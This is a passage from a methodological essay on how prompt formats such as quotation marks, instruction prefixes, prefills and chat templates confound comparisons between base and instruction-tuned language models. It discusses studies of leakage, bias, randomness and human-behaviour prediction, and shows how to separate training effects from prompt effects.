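> {"sentence": "He likes yellow. He works as a

In valid JSON, a line break can appear inside a quoted value only as an escape code, so a model that has learned the format should rarely produce a raw newline there. An opened code fence allows any number of newlines and ends the text at the closing fence, which makes it better for answers of several paragraphs. Both may make the output more like what programmers put in them, such as short field values and sample data.

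### What the mark does to the text

An opening quotation mark implies a speaker, so the output may use "I" more often, contain more contractions, and express opinions that a narrator would not. Someone who says "He likes yellow" is talking about an acquaintance, but without the mark the same words could open a short story. If the program does not stop at the closing mark, the model will probably continue with "she said" or something similar and turn the text into a scene. Training data also contains pages of famous quotations, where each quotation is followed by a name and then another quotation on a different subject, so the opening mark could cause the topic change it is meant to prevent. This risk is highest for short, general statements, because they already read like aphorisms.

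Quotations also tend to be short. Suppose the model closes the quotation with probability 25% after each sentence. The output then averages four sentences, and only 0.75⁴, or 32%, of outputs reach a fifth. If the tuned model writes eight sentences, the difference in length is due to the opening quotation mark at least as much as to the training. An experimenter can ignore the closing mark and let the model continue, but then the mark no longer determines where the output ends.

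If the program stops at the first quotation mark, it cuts off any passage that contains dialogue. In printed English, a speech of several paragraphs traditionally has an opening mark at the start of each paragraph and a closing mark only at the end. Straight opening and closing marks are identical, so the program would stop at the start of the second paragraph. Single quotation marks are worse because they look like apostrophes, and the program would stop in the middle of "doesn't". Reif and colleagues chose curly braces partly because they seldom occur in ordinary sentences.

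Tokenization affects where the prompt should end. Guidance's *The Art of Prompt Design*, a tutorial for a library that controls model output, includes an example in which a base model continues a web link cut off just after "http:". The model adds a space before the two slashes, which makes the link invalid. In the training text the colon and slashes normally form one token, so a colon on its own suggests that slashes don't follow. Quotation marks have the same problem in tokenizers that join a mark to the space before it, to the first letters after it or to a preceding full stop. Ending the prompt directly after the opening mark is safer than adding a space, which may force the next word to start with an unusual token. The program should look for the closing mark in the decoded text, because a search for one particular token can miss a mark joined to a full stop.

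The effect of such details is hard to predict. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) tested 30 characters as the separator between examples in a prompt. Depending on the character, one tuned Llama 3.1 model scored from 35% to 75% on the same benchmark, while a tuned Gemma 2 model's scores varied far less. The 30 characters did not include the quotation mark, and the models were tuned and answering multiple-choice questions. Even so, this variation is a reason not to generalize from one cue and one model to all base models.

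### The alternatives

The simplest alternative is to cut the output at the first newline. In *How to stop prompt from outputting on two lines*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one reply recommends doing this by making the newline a stop sequence. This adds nothing to the prompt, which makes it attractive for comparisons, but it removes good lines along with bad ones. When Wang and colleagues looked at what Olmo-3-7B wrote after a single newline in responses to maths problems, 24% of the continuations began with "Problem", presumably a new exercise, and 29% began with "Answer". After a blank line, 95% began with "Okay" and went on to work on the problem given. A cut at the first newline would have discarded all of these continuations. It biases a study towards short, single-paragraph outputs, and it doesn't remove a change of subject within the first line.

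Document framing rewords the request as text that a document might contain. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), which studied how models describe topics such as climate and poverty, gave tuned models a direct instruction to describe something in a sentence and gave base models a sentence that began "If I had to describe" and ended "I would write the following:". *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) gives the general reason, which is that base models often need an instruction framed as context rather than as a command. The frame gives the model far more information than a quotation mark does about what kind of text should come next, but it also introduces more differences that the experimenter didn't intend to test. In this case, only the base model writes as a person imagining how they would describe something, which could easily affect tone and hedging.

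A frame can also suggest the wrong kind of document. One prompt in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* is a request for a creative solution to an overworked student's problem. The base version of Gemma 3 12B continued with "There will be partial credit for good ideas that might just work", as if the prompt came from an exam paper.

Examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) show the model the pattern to follow. Without examples, the pretrained model used by Reif and colleagues might respond to a rewriting request with something like "Here are more writing tips and tricks." For a version of the model tuned on dialogue, 25.4% of outputs were invalid without examples, compared with 0.6% with a fixed set of examples of other rewriting tasks. URIAL, the method introduced in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), uses a system prompt and as few as three fixed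 examples to make a base model answer like an assistant. Strong base models using URIAL outperformed their tuned versions.

Using examples in the prompt can hide some of what tuning changed. If the examples are in an assistant's style, the base model copies that style and becomes more like the tuned model. It can also carry over the examples' content. When Reynolds and McDonell added one example to their label format, the larger model's score fell from 33.3 to 27.6. Judging from the outputs, GPT-3 seemed to have continued the example as if it were the previous part of a story. With ten examples, the score returned to 33.4. Several varied examples are therefore safer than one, although the model can still copy the style they share.

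Classifier-free guidance changes the choice of tokens and leaves the prompt alone. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it from image generation. At each step the model computes next-token probabilities twice, with the prompt $c$ and without it, and the program exaggerates the difference. For a token $w$ after the output so far, $o$,

$$\log \hat p(w) = \log p(w \mid o) + \gamma\,\bigl[\log p(w \mid c, o) - \log p(w \mid o)\bigr] + \text{constant}.$$

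With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary sampling, and larger values give the prompt more weight. In an invented example, the token "Painting" has a probability of 2% with the prompt and 0.1% without it, while "Advertisement" has 10% either way. Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 1.5 takes "Painting" from a fifth as likely as "Advertisement" to about nine tenths as likely, because only the probability of "Painting" depends on the prompt.

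Sanchez and colleagues tested this mostly on benchmarks with short answers. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model improved from 73.6% to 81.3% at $\gamma = 1.5$. The same model got slightly worse on TriviaQA and WinoGrande. These scores measure correct answers, not whether a long continuation stays on topic. The method nearly doubles the computation and makes the output less varied. In tests where tuned models wrote out their reasoning, a low $\gamma$ improved accuracy but a high one reduced it.

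Sanchez and colleagues' method would be a particularly bad choice for studying semantic leakage. "Yellow" is part of the prompt, so guidance would probably make "school bus driver" more likely for the same reason that it makes on-topic text more likely. The method is also a poor choice for studying diversity, because it narrows the distribution being studied.

A soft prompt replaces written words with learned numbers. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), the model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts a series of vectors that the network processes as if they came before the text. The vectors need not correspond to real words, so they can express more than a written prompt can. The paper used this method because written instructions, such as a request to summarize a table, failed for most pretrained models of the time. An experimenter could train a soft prompt on texts that stay on one subject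 and put it in front of every test fragment. But this would give the base model some extra training, even with its weights unchanged, and its outputs would partly reflect the training texts. An opening quotation mark also biases the outputs, but anyone can see it in the prompt and remove it to check its effect.

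## What does a fixed instruction do to an instruction-tuned model?

An opening quotation mark works on a base model because the prompt ends while the quotation is still open. With an instruction-tuned model, the chat template closes the user's turn after the same fragment, so the model may reasonably respond with a clarifying question.

An instruction prefix removes the reason for a clarifying question. "Complete the sentence: He likes yellow. He works as a" is a finished message that contains a request, and in instruction data the requested text usually follows such a request. In the first section's formula, the prefix shifts probability away from the intents "the user sent this by mistake" and "the user wants a comment", and toward "the user wants the missing words".

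The form of the answer stays open. These three invented replies all do what the prefix asks:

> painter.

> He likes yellow. He works as a painter.

> He works as a florist, surrounded by sunflowers all day!

Only the reply "painter." can follow the fragment directly. The reply that repeats the whole text also repeats "yellow", which distorts any measure of how close the output is to that word. The florist reply reads like an answer to a small writing exercise. Schoolwork and quizzes often include sentences to complete, where some answers are better than others, so the prefix might lead a tuned model to choose a fitting job when the experimenter wanted a likely one. This is a guess, but a second run with a different prefix, such as "Continue this text:", would test it.

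### The prefix in a study of bias

In their leakage test, Chen and colleagues put "Complete the sentence:" before every sentence-completion prompt for the tuned models and gave the base models no prefix. They tested the base and tuned versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. They wanted to know why semantic leakage happens. A model may build a profile of the person and infer that a man who likes yellow might enjoy driving a school bus, or the word "yellow" may sway the output no matter whom it describes.

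One experiment used 246 prompts in three versions. The first used a pronoun throughout ("He likes koalas. His favorite food is"), the second used the same name twice, and the third named two different people ("Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"). With two people, every model's Leak-Rate stayed above 50%, the level that indicates no leakage, and four of the nine models leaked more than they did with one person. This leakage can't come from a profile the model has built of Michael, because the prompt doesn't describe him.

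In the second part of the study, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to gender. They collected 124 concepts with a stereotyped gender, such as a cosmetics store or a hardware store, and asked for the likely gender of "someone" who had either shopped there or only walked past. For concepts associated with women, the share of female answers rose from 14.2% in the control prompts to 34.8% when the person had walked past. Over all concepts, walking past shifted the answers toward the stereotype 73% as much as shopping did. These figures pool base and tuned models. In the next-word probabilities of the four base models, walking past had 81% as much effect as shopping.

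A program labelled each response female, male or neutral by looking for words such as "she" and "man". It used "neutral" for every response without a clear result, so a tuned model's refusal and a base model's drift to another subject got the same label as the answer "a person". Claude checked 18,240 labels for the researchers and found errors in only 0.31% of them, but even a correct "neutral" label doesn't distinguish between these cases, which matters when comparing model types.

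Gemini often replied conversationally despite the prefix, so the researchers gave it a stricter instruction: supply just the missing words, add no explanation and don't repeat the given text. The second and third invented replies above would break this instruction. Gemini therefore had a different prompt from the other tuned models.

### What an identical prefix cancels

Chen and colleagues argue that the prefix cannot affect their comparison, because it is the same for the prompt with the concept and the control prompt without it. Let $s_m(\text{concept}, P)$ be the average similarity between the concept and model $m$'s outputs when the prompt contains the concept and has prefix $P$, and let $s_m(\text{control}, P)$ be the same for the control prompt. The effect of the concept is

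$$D_m(P) = s_m(\text{concept}, P) - s_m(\text{control}, P).$$

If the prefix adds the same amount to both terms, it drops out. The Leak-Rate counts which output of each pair is closer instead of subtracting averages, but the logic is the same. A comparison between model types is a different quantity,

$$D_{\text{tuned}}(P) - D_{\text{base}}(\text{no prefix}),$$

where the prefix appears on one side only. If it makes the tuned model more sensitive to the concept, or less, the change shows up as a difference between the models.

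Even within one model, the prefix's effect cancels out only if it is the same for both prompts. It was not the same in Gemini's conversational replies. The "trick question" reply mentions horses because the prompt mentions them, and nothing in the control prompt would lead a reply to do so. Cutting replies at the first full stop doesn't help either, because that reply's first sentence ends in an exclamation mark.

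Suppose, with invented numbers, that proper completions have a Leak-Rate of 65%, and that a third of the replies are conversational and always repeat the concept. The measured rate is then 2/3 × 65 + 1/3 × 100, or 77%, although both prompts had the same prefix. A base model whose completions also leak at 65% would seem 12 points less prone to leakage. Chen and colleagues changed Gemini's prefix to avoid this problem, so their own procedure shows that identical prefixes are not always harmless.

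Their main conclusions are still fairly safe. Within each model, the comparisons between one person and two, and between shopping and walking past, use the same prefix on both sides, so conversational replies could produce the result only if they were more common on one side. The study is much weaker evidence on whether tuning increases leakage.

### "We are" as an unfinished message

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had more trouble with a much shorter fragment in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, a study of whether models write more favourably about "us" than about "them". For each model, they collected 1,000 usable sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", then used a classifier to label each one positive, neutral or negative.

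Most base models needed only the two opening words. GPT-4 typically replied "Sorry, it seems like your message got cut off" and asked for the rest. The researchers then asked, "Can you help me finish a sentence? The sentence is: we are". This nearly always produced the same sentences, and raising the temperature didn't help. Of the ten examples listed, five are about being ready for a challenge (two of them identical) and three offer to assist the user. Those three seem to describe the assistant itself, which makes them a poor measure of attitudes to a group.

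The study's final prompt gave the model a random sentence from C4, a collection of web text, as context, followed by "Now generate a sentence starting with 'We are'" (or "They are"). Changing the context made the outputs more varied. For the tuned model J2-Jumbo-Instruct, the share of "We are" sentences that passed the filter for length and repetition rose from 8% with the bare opening to 56% with the final prompt. If a model writes one cheerful sentence a hundred times, the filter removes most of the copies, so the results reflect the range of sentences a model can write more than what it usually writes.

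Hu and colleagues report two odds ratios per model. One compares the odds of a positive sentence after "We are" with the odds after "They are" (ingroup solidarity). The other compares the odds of a negative sentence after "They are" with the odds after "We are" (outgroup hostility). A value of 1 means no difference. For example, the tuned Gemma 7B, given the bare openings, wrote 127 negative sentences about "them" and 16 about "us", so its hostility is

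$$\frac{127/873}{16/984} \approx 8.9,$$

or 8.66 after adjustment for sentence length and repeated words.

Across 56 models, most of them base models, the bare opening gave scores of 1.93 for solidarity and 2.15 for hostility. Human sentences from web text scored 1.68 and 1.69. With the final prompt, the tuned models mostly scored below 2, and GPT-4 showed almost no bias, at 1.04 and 1.00. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning can reduce these biases. A later version of *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* extends the survey to 77 models.

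But the two groups of models had different prompts, and seven tuned models that could handle both show how much this matters:

| Tuned model | Solidarity, bare opening | Solidarity, final prompt | Hostility, bare opening | Hostility, final prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly 2.0 3B | 2.31 | 1.19 | 2.69 | 1.89 |
| Dolly 2.0 7B | 1.80 | 0.98 | 1.70 | 1.43 |
| Dolly 2.0 12B | 1.96 | 0.99 | 1.91 | 1.96 |
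| J2-Jumbo-Instruct | 2.01 | 1.45 | 2.03 | 1.14 |
| text-davinci-003 | 2.61 | 1.29 | 1.89 | 1.59 |
| text-bison@001 | 0.96 | 1.54 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.94 | 1.32 | 8.66 | 1.27 |

Gemma is the most striking case. With the bare opening, its base and tuned versions had almost the same hostility, 8.42 and 8.66. With the fixed instruction, the tuned version's hostility was 1.27. Comparing that with the base version's 8.42 would credit tuning with a drop that appeared only when the prompt changed. Alternatively, tuning may have reduced hostility, but only for prompts that look like requests. The bare opening is unlike the prompts used in tuning, so it may bring back the base model's habits. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

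Changing the prompt also changes what the words refer to. After a context sentence about running shoes, "They are" probably leads to a remark about the shoes, such as "lightweight and comfortable", which is no evidence about attitudes to other people. Hu and colleagues argue that random contexts introduce no bias overall. Randomness does average out the effect of any one topic, but not the effect of having a context at all, and the base models were given none.

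They also compared related models of equal size, such as BLOOM and its tuned version, BLOOMZ. Tuning multiplied the hostility odds ratio by 0.76 and left solidarity unchanged. The study reports results for BLOOMZ and OPT-IML, another tuned family, only with the bare opening, so the change of prompt affects this comparison less. It suggests that tuning has a modest effect on hostility, at least in these older models.

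The reverse test gave the base models part of a dialogue between a human and an assistant, after which another human joined in and asked for help completing "They are". With this prompt, some base models showed less solidarity, but all showed significant hostility. The researchers suspect that the prompt introduced its own bias, because some of the dialogues contained hostile remarks about other groups.

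*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns and Social Groups* (2026) found that tuning often narrowed the sentiment gap between "us" and "them", but the toxicity gap was more persistent. How large the effect of tuning appears therefore depends on the measure as well as the prompt.

### One word only

Adding a few words to an instruction can change a score by several points. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three tuned models passages containing a false claim, such as that the BBC develops macOS, and counted how often the models answered from the passage. They kept only questions on which a model did not answer from the passage when given no further instruction. Among other methods, they tried adding an instruction after the passage, in ten wordings.

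Depending on which of the ten prefixes was used, the share of answers that followed the passage ranged from 55% to 96% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 40% to 69% for Mistral 7B and from 66% to 99% for Gemma 2 9B. The ranking of the prefixes was not the same for all three models. "Answer the question based on the context" came fifth for Llama and last for Gemma. A researcher who tries several prefixes on one model and uses the best one on all of them can therefore unintentionally favour that model.

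Each instruction ended with "Answer with one word only". When Dinh Ho and colleagues removed this request, the score for the same wording fell from 0.961 to 0.885 on Mistral and from 0.994 to 0.806 on Gemma. The paper's main results list 0.689 for Mistral's best instruction, so the two Mistral scores here need some caution, and the difference between them is more informative than either score alone.

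The cause is clearest in Gemma's answers. Without the request for a one-word answer, the model would write "Yerevan is the capital city of Munich" and then add that this is incorrect in reality. An answer counted as following the passage only if the model didn't retract it, and a one-word answer has no room for a retraction. The request may therefore have raised the score by cutting off the objection, without reducing the model's tendency to object.

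The same applies to Gemini's stricter prefix, which forbids explanations. Banning comments works well when a study needs a job title. But in a study of opinions or safety, the comments may be what post-training added, and a prefix that suppresses them will make the tuned model look more like its base version.

### Writing the start of the answer

A prefill puts the fragment at the start of the model's own answer, so the model continues it without being asked to and can't reply that the message was cut off. Most chat templates still place a user turn before the answer, so the experimenter has to choose text for that turn, and that text is also a prompt.

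Prefilling might also have let Chen and colleagues compare the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word in instruction-tuned models, a measurement they had to limit to base models. When the assistant's turn is already open, the next token is more likely to be an ordinary word. Ending the turn might still be more probable after a complete sentence, but the ratio of the probabilities of "she" and "he" could be usable.

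Models that write out their reasoning before answering are harder to prefill. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, studied how nine tuned models change the opinions in posts they edit. To measure the models' own opinions, the researchers began each answer with "Regarding {topic}, I believe that", with a topic such as abortion filled in. For the four reasoning models, they replaced the prefill with a formatting rule in the system prompt telling the model to start its final answer with exactly that text.

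The rule produces answers that look similar to prefilled ones, but a prefill commits the model to stating a belief before it has generated anything. A model given the rule can first reason about the subject and what the user wants, and it can also break the rule. This may partly explain differences between the five ordinary models and the four reasoning models. Prefilling all nine would make the formats match but would remove the reasoning.

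With commercial models, an experimenter can prefill only where the provider's interface allows it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found 22 models that accepted prefills through OpenRouter, a service offering models from many companies. They kept the eight with enough stable preferences to test whether models can tell inserted text from text they wrote themselves.

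The test used harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. For each model, the researchers kept only questions that it answered the same way across seven phrasings. They then inserted text in one of three places: the model's reasoning, roughly the first 25 words of its answer, or an earlier turn of the conversation. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of its text had come from someone else. They also recorded whether it went back to its usual choice, which they call resistance.

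When the inserted text argued against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected it in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was inserted, and it never mistook its own text for an insertion. When questioned more explicitly, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. With a prefilled answer, Claude identified the text as foreign but still followed it in 28% of cases, and in another 12% it returned to its own preference without identifying anything as foreign. In one example, it finished a paragraph praising blockbuster games, added a dividing line, and then chose indie games.

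This matters less for a neutral fragment, because resistance was far more common when the text contradicted the model's preference than when it agreed. Few models have a stable preference about, for example, the job of a man who likes yellow. Models also rarely mentioned replaced text without being asked. In a separate test, 14 models continued conversations with replaced turns, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement.

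Style is a bigger concern for continuation studies. The Claude models detected inserted reasoning much more often when another model had reworded it, and Claude Opus 4.5 also detected hidden formatting tags that the researchers' software had left in a transcript. Human-written test sentences don't sound like an assistant, so a model may detect the mismatch and return to its usual style after the first sentence. Wang and colleagues found that imitating the model's own style reduced detection, but an experimenter who needs the same human-written text in every condition can't do this. Stopping at the end of the first sentence avoids most of the problem. For longer continuations, the experimenter can score the first sentence and the rest separately to show whether the assistant's voice returns.

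## Should both models get the same prompt?

When the base model gets an opening cue and the tuned model gets an instruction prefix, a difference in their results can come from the training or the prompt. Separating the two effects takes four measurements, one for each model with each prompt, but many studies make only two or three.

### Splitting the difference

Let $M(m, p)$ be the value measured for model $m$ with prompt $p$, such as an accuracy or a Leak-Rate. Write $B$ for the base model, $I$ for the instruction-tuned model, and $p_B$ and $p_I$ for the prompts that suit them. A native-format comparison gives each model the prompt format that suits its training, so it measures $M(I,p_I) - M(B,p_B)$. Adding and subtracting $M(B,p_I)$ splits this gap in two:

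$$M(I,p_I) - M(B,p_B) = [M(I,p_I) - M(B,p_I)] + [M(B,p_I) - M(B,p_B)].$$

In the first bracket only the model changes, so it is a training effect. In the second only the prompt changes, so it is a prompt effect. Take these invented scores:

| | Base model's prompt | Tuned model's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 20 |
| Tuned model | 50 | 70 |

The native-format gap is 70 − 40, or 30. The formula splits it into a training effect of 50 and a prompt effect of −20. We could instead add and subtract $M(I,p_B)$, which is 50 in the table. The training effect is then 50 − 40, or 10, and the prompt effect is 70 − 50, or 20. Both splits add up to 30 and are equally valid arithmetically.

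A researcher who has only the 40 and the 70 can't tell how much of the difference comes from training and how much from the prompts. Training might add 30 points whatever the prompt, or it might add nothing, in which case either model could score 40 with the base model's prompt and 70 with the tuned model's.

The training effects of 50 and 10 differ by 40 points. This difference, which statisticians call an interaction, measures how much the effect of training depends on the prompt. One number can describe the effect of training if the interaction is near zero, but if it is large, the effect has to be given for a specific prompt. The average of the two training effects is 30, which equals the native-format gap only because the prompt effects of −20 and 20 cancel out. In general, the native-format gap equals the average training effect plus the average prompt effect.

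### The same prompt for both

If both models get the same prompt, any difference between their outputs must come from training or chance. This matters most when the prompt itself could produce the feature being studied. In a study of writing style, for example, a casual prompt tends to produce a casual answer.

The objection to identical prompts is that the same text can be a different task for each model, as the first section explained. In the invented example, a study with identical prompts would report either 10 or 50, depending on which model's prompt it used, and the 50 might mostly reflect the base model's inability to handle the format.

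Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave every model the same plain-text passages to complete and then checked this objection. They tested 41 open models, 21 of them tuned, on a psychology task about what other people believe. In one story, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. The text ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities of "garage" and "fridge" as the next word. In half of the 192 passages, the character is present for the move, which changes the right answer.

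The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model reached 74.5%, and people scored about 82.7%. In a regression on model size, amount of training text and tuning, only size predicted accuracy. However, an unsuitable prompt could have hidden a benefit of tuning.

Trott and colleagues retested the 21 tuned models in their own chat templates. The user's turn ended with a question ("Where does David think the wine is?"), and the assistant's turn began with a prefill, "David thinks the wine is in the". Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, a small but statistically significant increase. The highest score of any tuned model still came from plain completion. The choice of prompt did not change the study's main conclusion that no model matched people.

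The choice of prompt matters a little more for the effect of tuning. The published averages imply that the 20 base models scored about 53%. The gap between tuned and base models is then about 6 points with identical prompts and about 9 points in native formats, so roughly 30% of the native-format gap comes from the prompt. Neither gap isolates the effect of tuning, because the base group includes the Pythia models, which have no tuned versions in the study. The study also never tested the base models with the question format, so one of the four combinations of model type and prompt is missing.

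*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how well base and tuned Qwen2.5 models' orderings of pairs agreed with a reference ordering, first with the same plain prompt for both and then with Qwen's chat template for both. The tuned model agreed more at every size and in both formats, but the size of its lead depended on the prompt. With the template, the average margin grew sharply for the tuned models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

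### A suitable prompt for each

Native formats are the right choice for some questions. A researcher who wants to know which of two models better imitates survey respondents will use each model in the way that works best, so the native-format gap answers the question and the researcher doesn't need to split it. Native formats also avoid inputs that neither developers nor users would give the model. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), a typical example, gave all its models the same short introduction, then gave tuned models a direct question, in their chat template if they had one, and base models a statement to complete.

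Given this decomposition, a native-format gap is not the effect of training. A model also has many suitable prompts, and the official format may not be the best one. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 maths questions with and without the chat template, keeping the wording fixed. The template lowered accuracy on all six, usually by a substantial amount, so the study left it out of its main experiments. On those questions, a native-format comparison that followed the developer's documentation would have understated how well the tuned models could do.

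An experimenter can keep each model's native format and still remove the most important differences between the formats. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, did this in a study of how models pick a "random" whole number from 1 to N. The base models completed a pattern of two solved examples that ended in "A:". The tuned models got the request in their chat template, with the prefill "Answer: ". Without the prefill, a tuned model might open with something other than a number, as Qwen3-0.6B did with "Sure" at a probability of 41%. The base model's prompt already forces a number to come next, so comparing it with an unprefilled chat would mix the effect of training with the effect of forcing the answer.

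Ansari calculated the probability of each number from the model's token probabilities instead of drawing samples. The calculation includes the probability that the model stops right after the number, which keeps "1" separate from the start of "17". The distance from a perfectly even choice is then

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|P(n) - \frac{1}{N}\right|,$$

where $P(n)$ is the probability of $n$ among valid answers. It is 0 for an even choice and, with 30 numbers, 0.967 for a model that always gives the same one.

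In all 15 usable pairs, the tuned model's choices were further from uniform than the base model's. The distance rose from 0.135 to 0.966 for Gemma 3 4B, whose tuned version chose 17 practically every time. The smallest change was in SmolLM2 1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260. Two other pairs were unusable because the tuned model rarely answered with only a number.

The prompts still differ, as Ansari acknowledges. Only the base models' prompts included examples, and their two different answers, 4 and 9, may make varied answers more likely. Removing the prefill changed the distance by less than 0.04 in five of the most predictable tuned models, so a rise of 0.83 is very unlikely to be a prompt effect. The two examples might still explain a good part of SmolLM2's 0.115. The favourite number is less stable. Tuned Qwen3-1.7B gave 15 a probability of 99% with the prefill and gave 12 a probability of 81%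 without it.

The prompt mismatch makes one of Ansari's findings more convincing. Base models chose multiples of 10 about as often as they would if every number were equally likely, while tuned models almost never did. If the examples 4 and 9 had any effect, they should have steered base models away from round numbers, which would have narrowed the gap between the models. The examples may have exaggerated another finding, that base models choose 1 and N less often than other numbers, because neither example answer is at the end of its range.

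Other studies could not make the formats similar enough and acknowledged the problem. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* concludes that post-training amplified a philosophical way of writing already present in the base model, but it treats this as consistent with the data, not established, because only the tuned Qwen3-1.7B had chat-formatted prompts. The base model has no chat-format measurement because it produced gibberish in that format, but the tuned model could have been run on the raw text too. That run would have measured the effect of training for at least one prompt.

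*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found a different limit in a study of written-out reasoning with Gemma 2 9B. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 20 to 54 points, depending on the source of the questions, and brought it much closer to the tuned model's. But the models still differed greatly in format, with the base model writing its reasoning in the required numbered steps at most 22% of the time. The paper concludes that comparing the two models would confound tuning with whatever draws out that format.

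*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* compared attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, in the tuned and base models. The ten most influential early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Only the tuned model had a chat template, which may account for some of this difference.

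### Crossing models with prompts

A crossed design tests every model type with every prompt format. With two models and two formats, it measures the effect of training under each format, the effect of format on each model, and the interaction, so readers can choose the comparison that fits their question. However, it doubles the number of runs and covers only the formats the experimenter chose. A more serious objection is that one of the four scores may be meaningless. If a base model produces gibberish in a chat template, the output can still be scored, but it may not be an attempt at the task.

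Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, made three of the four measurements. The study asked eight pairs of models, with up to 9 billion parameters, questions that invite them to talk about themselves. The base models got plain text, and the tuned models got the same questions both as plain text and in their chat templates. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each response contained a disclaimer ("As an AI, I don't have feelings") or a claim of inner experience ("I feel"):

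| | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claim of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

For disclaimers, the native-format gap is 41 points. Training accounts for 24 of those points when both models get plain text, and adding the template to the tuned model accounts for the other 17. Both effects have the same sign, so a native-format study would overstate the plain-text effect of training but get its direction right.

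In native formats, tuned models make claims of experience less often than base models (1% against 5.5%). With plain text for both, they make them almost three times as often (15% against 5.5%). The template lowers the tuned models' rate by 14 points, which more than cancels the rise from tuning, so a comparison in native formats would get even the direction of tuning's effect wrong. A researcher could report, with correct figures, either that tuning suppresses talk of feelings or that it encourages such talk. This is a practical worry because the first section's "philosophy" comparison used a similar kind of question.

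The share of a gap that comes from the prompt can also vary between questions. The judge scored self-reference from 0 to 2. On the questions about the model itself, base models averaged 0.72, tuned models with plain text 1.27, and tuned models with the template 1.90, so almost half of the native-format gap remains when both models get plain text. On open-ended prompts such as "There is no user request. Generate.", the averages were 0.04, 0.09 and 0.63, so less than a tenth of the gap remains.

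Maczan did not run base models in a chat template, so the effect of training in that format is unknown. In three of the tuned models, Maczan found a pattern of activations associated with disclaimers. Adding it while Gemma 2 9B answered in plain text raised the disclaimer rate from 52% to 75%, the same rate as with the template. The template thus seems to activate a tendency the tuned model already has. This complicates the decomposition because the template's tokens have their effect largely as a result of tuning, so what is labeled a prompt effect on the tuned model can itself be a product of training.

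### 120 pairs of models and four kinds of game

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) used a fully crossed design on a much larger scale to test whether base or tuned models better predict what people do in multi-round games. The study covered 120 model pairs from 23 families, ranging from 135 million to 72 billion parameters, and 10,050 human decisions.

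In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller describes products to a buyer over 20 rounds, and the buyer has to learn whether to trust the descriptions. In the negotiation game, the players negotiate the price of a single item. The fourth group is two classic games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, each repeated ten times. All the human players faced language models but didn't know this for certain.

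Each prompt set out the rules and the history of the game up to a decision, and ended with an opened JSON field:

> {"decision": "

This is an opening cue like those described earlier, and here the tuned models got it too. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject", to add up to 1, then calculated the correlation between each model's probability of "accept" and what the players did. The model with the higher correlation in each pair won the comparison.

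They excluded a pair from a game if either model gave the answer tokens less than 80% of its probability on average, or if neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. Of 480 possible comparisons, 235 remained. In native formats, with plain text for the base model and the chat template for the tuned one, the base models won by a wide margin:

| Game | Human decisions | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
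|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

That is a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both models got plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both got the tuned model's chat template. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the advantage "resides in the model weights, not in the prompt format".

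The first half of this claim holds up well. If the format alone had produced the advantage, it should have disappeared when both models used the same format. But base models still won about 83% of the comparisons when both models used plain text and 84% when both used the template, compared with 91% when each used its native format.

The second half is too strong, because the ratio nearly halved. In the decomposition, a native-format gap larger than both same-format gaps means the template made predictions worse for both kinds of model. Pairing an untemplated base model with a templated tuned one therefore adds a prompt effect that favours the base model. This reading assumes that the ratios reflect average differences in correlation and that all three cover much the same pairs. The second assumption is uncertain, since a model can pass the 80% filter in one format and fail it in another.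 Shapira and colleagues report only ratios for the shared formats, not the number of pairs or the size of the differences.

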